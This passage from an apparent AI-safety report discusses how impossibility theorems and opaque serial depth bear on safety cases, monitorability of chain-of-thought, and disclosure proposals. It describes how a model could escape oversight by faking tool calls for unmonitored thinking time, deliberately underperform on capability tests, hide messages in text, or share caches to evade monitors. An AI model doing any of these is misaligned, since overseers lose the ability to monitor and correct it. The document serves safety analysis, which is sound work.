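Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from worst-case hardness that human-like AI will not arrive soon, and *The Alignment Trap* concludes from it that powerful AI will be impossible to verify. The first conclusion is reassuring and the second alarming, but both depend on assuming that the instance of a problem developers face must be intractable because some instances are. An optimist makes the same mistake by arguing that AI cannot become a dangerous hacker because no program can find every flaw in all software. A hacker needs only one flaw in the software under attack.

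Sikka and Sikka's theorem also has both reassuring and worrying implications. If agents had to fail at hard tasks, that would reassure people who fear AI-run cyberattacks. But Sikka and Sikka infer that agents also cannot reliably check each other's work on such tasks, which would worry a developer who uses one model to supervise another. Neither inference holds for agents that can run code.

Both sides also confuse the existence of errors with their rate. A proof that every model errs somewhere doesn't show that models are too unreliable to be useful or to be dangerous. The optimistic theorem of Suzuki and colleagues has a similar limitation, because its guarantee that errors become rare with enough data doesn't cover models trained on less.

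### The case for using such limits in policy

Brcic and Yampolskiy are more careful in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*. They treat impossibility theorems as guidelines, reminders and warnings for people who work on AI safety and policy, and conclude that some rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also find that some are too specific, or rely on too many implicit assumptions, to apply widely.

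On this view, regulators would do better to require monitoring, ways to limit damage, and evidence about failure rates than to require proof that a general-purpose system will never cause harm, because no general method can provide such proof. A developer who claims certainty should have to explain which restrictions on the system make a proof possible. If a single failure would be irreversible, the lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution even when failure is unlikely. How much caution depends on the probability of failure, which none of these theorems provides.

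## How a safety argument should use a formal limit

A theorem about an architecture does not give the probability that a particular system will fail, so anyone who cites the theorem in a safety argument has to show how it applies to that system. Seven questions help with this, and the flawed arguments about agents, hallucination and verification each fail at least one of them.

### Seven questions about a cited theorem

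1. Does the theorem cover this architecture and this numerical precision? Whoever cites it should list its assumptions and mark each as true, false or unknown for the model in question. For a closed model many will be unknown, and an unknown should lower confidence.
2. Is it conditional? If so, the argument should name the weakest conjecture that the proof needs and explain what would change if someone refuted it.
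3. At what size does it start to matter? The bound on chains of lookups, which for a one-layer network guarantees failure only beyond about 10⁸⁴ tokens, is useless here. The bound on single-vector search is more useful because it gives numbers of dimensions close to those of real systems.
4. Does it cover the whole system, including written text, tools, memory and other models? If it covers only the network, the argument must explain why the other parts can't supply the missing ability.
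5. Does it concern the worst case or typical cases? A proof that a model sometimes fails counts against relying on the model. It doesn't show that an attacker who can try many times will never succeed.
6. What cheap change would make it irrelevant? Examples are running the layers more often, letting loops share cached state, or switching on a code interpreter. If the developer can do this without retraining, the limit depends on a setting that may change overnight.
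7. Who would notice that change?

The last question is easy to forget because it isn't about mathematics. Outsiders learned about Astra's new architecture from a press report, which the company followed with a one-sentence statement about depth.

Outsiders can sometimes detect the effects of a change without knowing its cause. The post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) describes a test in which a model must give the result of a long chain of simple arithmetic with reasoning turned off. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. But it could guess some answers from statistical patterns, and its lead shrank to about threefold on versions of the test that block the most obvious shortcuts. Such a test can alert an evaluator that an old argument needs another look, but it can't show whether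 the cause is extra depth or better training.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot plan a long attack without visible reasoning. Under the *Safety Cases* framework, developers can assign a probability to each claim and combine these probabilities into an overall estimate. The table does this for four premises, with each probability conditional on the premises above it being true. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

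| Premise | Original model | After an architecture change |
|---|---|---|
| Results from late layers return to early ones only through text | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| The attack needs more serial steps than the model can take between tokens | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No tool, memory or other model does the hidden work | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| People or monitors can recognize the plan in the text | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.20 |

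The argument has a 58% chance of being sound for the original model. Almost all of the doubt comes from facts about the system and the attack. The mathematics adds hardly any, since anyone who knows the architecture can calculate a bound on its depth.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because only a short part of a long attack may need to stay hidden. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a model that wants to escape oversight doesn't need to work out the whole plan in one pass. It only has to find a way to fake its tool calls, the requests it sends to other software, and can then use the fake calls to gain unmonitored thinking time. The relevant number of steps is therefore the number it needs to escape monitoring.

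Now suppose the developer switches to a version that runs its layers four times per token, and tells nobody outside the company. The outside evaluator would still calculate 58%. Someone who knew about the loops, but not how they use the cache, might choose the numbers in the right-hand column, which lower the product to 20%. The first premise becomes less likely because the loops may share cached state, the second because the model can do more between tokens, and the fourth because the model has less need to write its plan down.

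An evaluator can allow for this in advance. If such a change has a 10% chance of happening before the next review, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 54%. If the chance is 50%, the probability falls to 39%.

The product is also a minimum for the probability that the claim is true. If a premise fails, the model might still be unable to plan the attack, for instance because its training never taught it to. But an argument that is 58% likely to be sound is far from enough on its own. *Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during a deployment. To be 99.9% sure that all four premises are true, we would need to be about 99.975% sure of each. Nobody can be that sure how much reasoning an attack takes.

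### Why the burden of proof differs

How certain a claim must be depends on what people will do if they believe it. Suppose wrongly removing a safeguard does 100 times as much harm as keeping an unnecessary one. A developer should then remove the safeguard only if the claim that would make it unnecessary is more than about 99% likely. By the same ratio, a 1% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify adding the safeguard.

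A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous needs the strongest evidence, because developers use it to justify going without safeguards. A claim that a model must reason visibly supports the use of a safeguard, a monitor that reads this reasoning. An error in that claim does less harm if the developer also keeps other protections, such as limits on what the model can access. If the developer drops those protections because the monitor seems sufficient, the claim needs evidence as strong as an inability claim does.

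A theorem-based warning that nobody can guarantee a system's safety needs less support when it leads to a modest precaution, such as an extra test or a way to shut the system down. Someone who uses the same theorem to argue that society should give up a useful technology, or that researchers should abandon a line of safety work, needs stronger evidence because the sacrifice is much greater.

These warnings fit well into what *Safety Cases* calls a risk case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case, much as a court hears both sides. The idea comes from Haddon-Cave's analysis of a British military aircraft crash, which recommended risk cases so that evaluators would focus on finding possible failures.

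### A limit beside capability tests

*Safety Cases* illustrates the difference between inability and control arguments with a robber who might steal a diamond. Pointing out that the robber is an infant is an inability argument, and pointing out that he is in jail is a control argument. By this standard, the worked example is a control argument, because it assumes the model may be capable of the attack and relies on a monitor to catch it.

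An inability argument usually rests on tests. A red team of experts lists strategies by which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe, then designs safer proxy tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops this argument for cyberattacks, breaking the main claim down into risk models, proxy tasks, test settings and results.

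The weak point is the step from "the model failed" to "the model cannot do it", because fine-tuning might not bring out an ability that the model has. *Safety Cases* lists several reasons this could happen: the training examples may show a different strategy from the one the model would use, there may be too few of them, the optimization may fail, or an advanced model might deliberately resist. A theorem about expressivity would rule out all of these explanations, but a theorem about learnability would not.

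Tests, in turn, compensate for the theorem's weak points. Because they are run on the actual model, with its tools and at realistic lengths, they can expose a false assumption that nobody thought to question.

The worked example shows how much an argument from formal limits and test results can strengthen each other. Suppose an evaluator would put the chance that the model can plan the attack unseen at 50% without the argument, and would return to 50% if one of its premises failed. Suppose also that tests would detect the ability 80% of the time if the model had it, and would never give a false positive. The table shows the remaining chance that the model has the ability.

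| Evidence | Original model | After the architecture change |
|---|---|---|
| Formal limit alone | 21% | 40% |
| Clean test results alone | 17% | 17% |
| Both | 5% | 12% |

These figures are also illustrative, and the right-hand column assumes that someone repeats the tests on the changed model. If nobody does, the evaluator believes that the chance is 5% when 40% would be more accurate. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. The 5% is only the chance that the model has the ability. For the chance of a catastrophe to be at most 0.1%, the chance that a model with the ability also tries, succeeds and gets past every other safeguard would have to be at most 2%.

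Measurement alone is largely enough for deciding whether to release a particular model next week. A developer has to run the tests anyway, and their results apply directly to the model, without conjectures or idealized networks. In the example, the limit lowers the remaining risk from 17% to 5% only because its premises were fairly likely, and it contributes much less after the architecture change.

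But tests have gaps that more testing doesn't close. Advanced models might deliberately do badly on them. Even if a model does its best and fails on a million inputs, it might succeed on others, and for some idealized transformers no formula gives a length of test input that would be enough. A developer also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a bound on depth needs only the planned architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that their program calculates a bound in a few seconds, compared with several hours to work one out and verify it by hand, and that the program's bound is about 28% higher. This is accurate enough to flag a design that would multiply the depth by ten.

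Inability arguments will also become less useful, whatever they rest on. *Safety Cases* rates capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but doubts that they will work for systems able to automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also expects developers to start with inability arguments and later need others. A formal limit could outlast the tests if it applied, because it wouldn't depend on how well the model was trained. *Safety Cases* accordingly gives formal proofs of safe behaviour its top rating for use with very powerful systems, but its lowest for practicality. The paper could not identify a formal property that would be enough to show a system is trustworthy.

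### Theorems with imperfect assumptions

A safety argument can use a theorem whose assumptions aren't exactly true if a small error in the assumptions causes only a small error in the conclusion. Engineers rely on proofs that assume Newtonian mechanics, for example, because at ordinary speeds the error is tiny and well understood.

The TC0 bound on a single transformer pass, for example, meets this test because it holds over such a wide range of numerical precision that a mistake about the exact number format is harmless. The proof that rules out a fixed margin of confidence at every length does not, because it stops working if a tiny constant in the normalization step is zero.

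A bound that is robust to one change in a model can still be fragile to another. If a looped model runs its layers three times per token instead of twice, its depth rises by half, and an argument with a wide margin survives. If the loops share cached state, depth grows with the length of the text, and no margin is wide enough. A proof about training can also be fragile if it treats training as a smooth descent, because real training takes finite steps that can carry the network into a different valley of the loss.

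More generally, a theorem of the form "if X is true, the system is safe" is valuable whenever people can be more confident of X than they could be of the system's safety directly. Suppose X is that loops never share cached state. An inspector with access to the code could check that much faster than they could test the model on every kind of attack. The theorem helps only if X includes everything the conclusion needs, and *Safety Cases* predicts that the weakest point of a formal argument will be whether its assumptions hold in the real world.

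### What developers could report

Outsiders need the developer's help to answer several of the seven questions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to do three things.

The first proposal is for companies to report regularly how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A company could keep its design secret by giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. Outside evaluators could verify a report by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to contact the evaluators if the report was false.

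The second is to test whether models can evade monitoring, and to let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. In one kind of test, a model works on an ordinary task while a red team tries to make it complete a harmful side task without the monitor noticing. The team starts with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improves the prompt, then fine-tunes the model. Redwood Research suggests a review every six months or so, and possibly another whenever a new method significantly increases depth. This approach uses the formal measure to decide when to test and bases conclusions about safety on the test results.

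The third is to publish a policy that explains which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against the ability to monitor.

The proposal acknowledges some gaps. Depth is an incomplete measure of hidden communication between models, because agents could exchange parts of their caches with only a small increase in depth. Companies would have to share some trade secrets, and they could redact others from the public version. As an additional or alternative measure, the proposal suggests comparing a new method's performance gain without written reasoning to its overall gain. A disproportionately large gain without written reasoning would suggest more hidden reasoning, whatever the architecture.

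Sheffield and colleagues describe another gap. A shallow model may learn from the outputs of a much deeper one and pick up skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text. The shallow model's depth would not change, so they want companies to disclose this kind of training.

Depth can also mislead in both directions, so a depth report is a poor substitute for monitoring tests. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises a whole text repeatedly, passes unreadable vectors from one revision to the next, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as having high depth. Yet *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary written chain of thought, while warning that later models of this kind may not. Astra has a modest reported depth, but its chain of thought is much harder to monitor than those of its predecessors.

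Redwood's plan is still the most direct answer to the question of who would notice a change. Its main weakness is that it is only a recommendation, so a company that wanted to hide a change could decline.

### Limits as design specifications

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, proposes a more constructive use of impossibility results. Guo calls such a result a design specification if designers can calculate the boundary from observable properties of the system, crossing it worsens performance by a known amount, and there is a rule for what to do instead. The model for this is Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably and shows that suitable codes can approach it. Engineers use this limit to work out how much a telephone line can carry.

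Guo's main example is a critical number of reasoning steps, about 27 for a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Up to that point, the model should reason in writing. Between 27 and 54 steps, designers should add redundant checks, and beyond 54 they should hand the task to a tool such as a symbolic planner. This is sensible engineering advice, and it lets designers use a discouraging result to make a decision before they build anything.

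The number 27 doesn't come from the theorem, however. Guo proves an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of layers, but with an unspecified constant. The usable formula is a fit to measurements:

2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(vector length).

If the number of layers doubles to 64, the fitted threshold rises only from 27 to 33, while the proved ceiling doubles. A designer who wants reliable answers can reasonably use the fitted threshold, but someone arguing that a model cannot carry out an attack needs the ceiling, and the theorem does not give its value.

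Guo illustrates the approach with a system that answers questions about financial regulation. It reached 87.4% accuracy on 300 questions, and removing its tools lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. But a typical question takes 12 steps, far below the 27 at which the rule calls for tools. The result shows that tools help, but gives little reason to believe that they become necessary at 27 steps.

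Developers can get past a formal limit by following the rule "beyond this depth, use a tool." If the advice is good, they will follow it, and a safety argument that their systems can't do something because of that limit will stop applying to those systems. A limit can support safety in the long run only if developers have a reason to stay within it.

Opaque serial depth could be a limit of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems that can reason at length, but with little of that reasoning hidden between readable steps. A developer could set a maximum depth before training and require any longer reasoning to pass through text. This meets two of Guo's three conditions, since developers can calculate the depth and the rule is clear. It doesn't meet the third, which requires knowing how much going over the maximum would increase the risk. The post on Astra's architecture cites one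 rough estimate, that a model with six to eight times as many layers would be twice as good at evading monitors in one set of tests. That estimate is for added layers, and running the same layers repeatedly may have quite a different effect.
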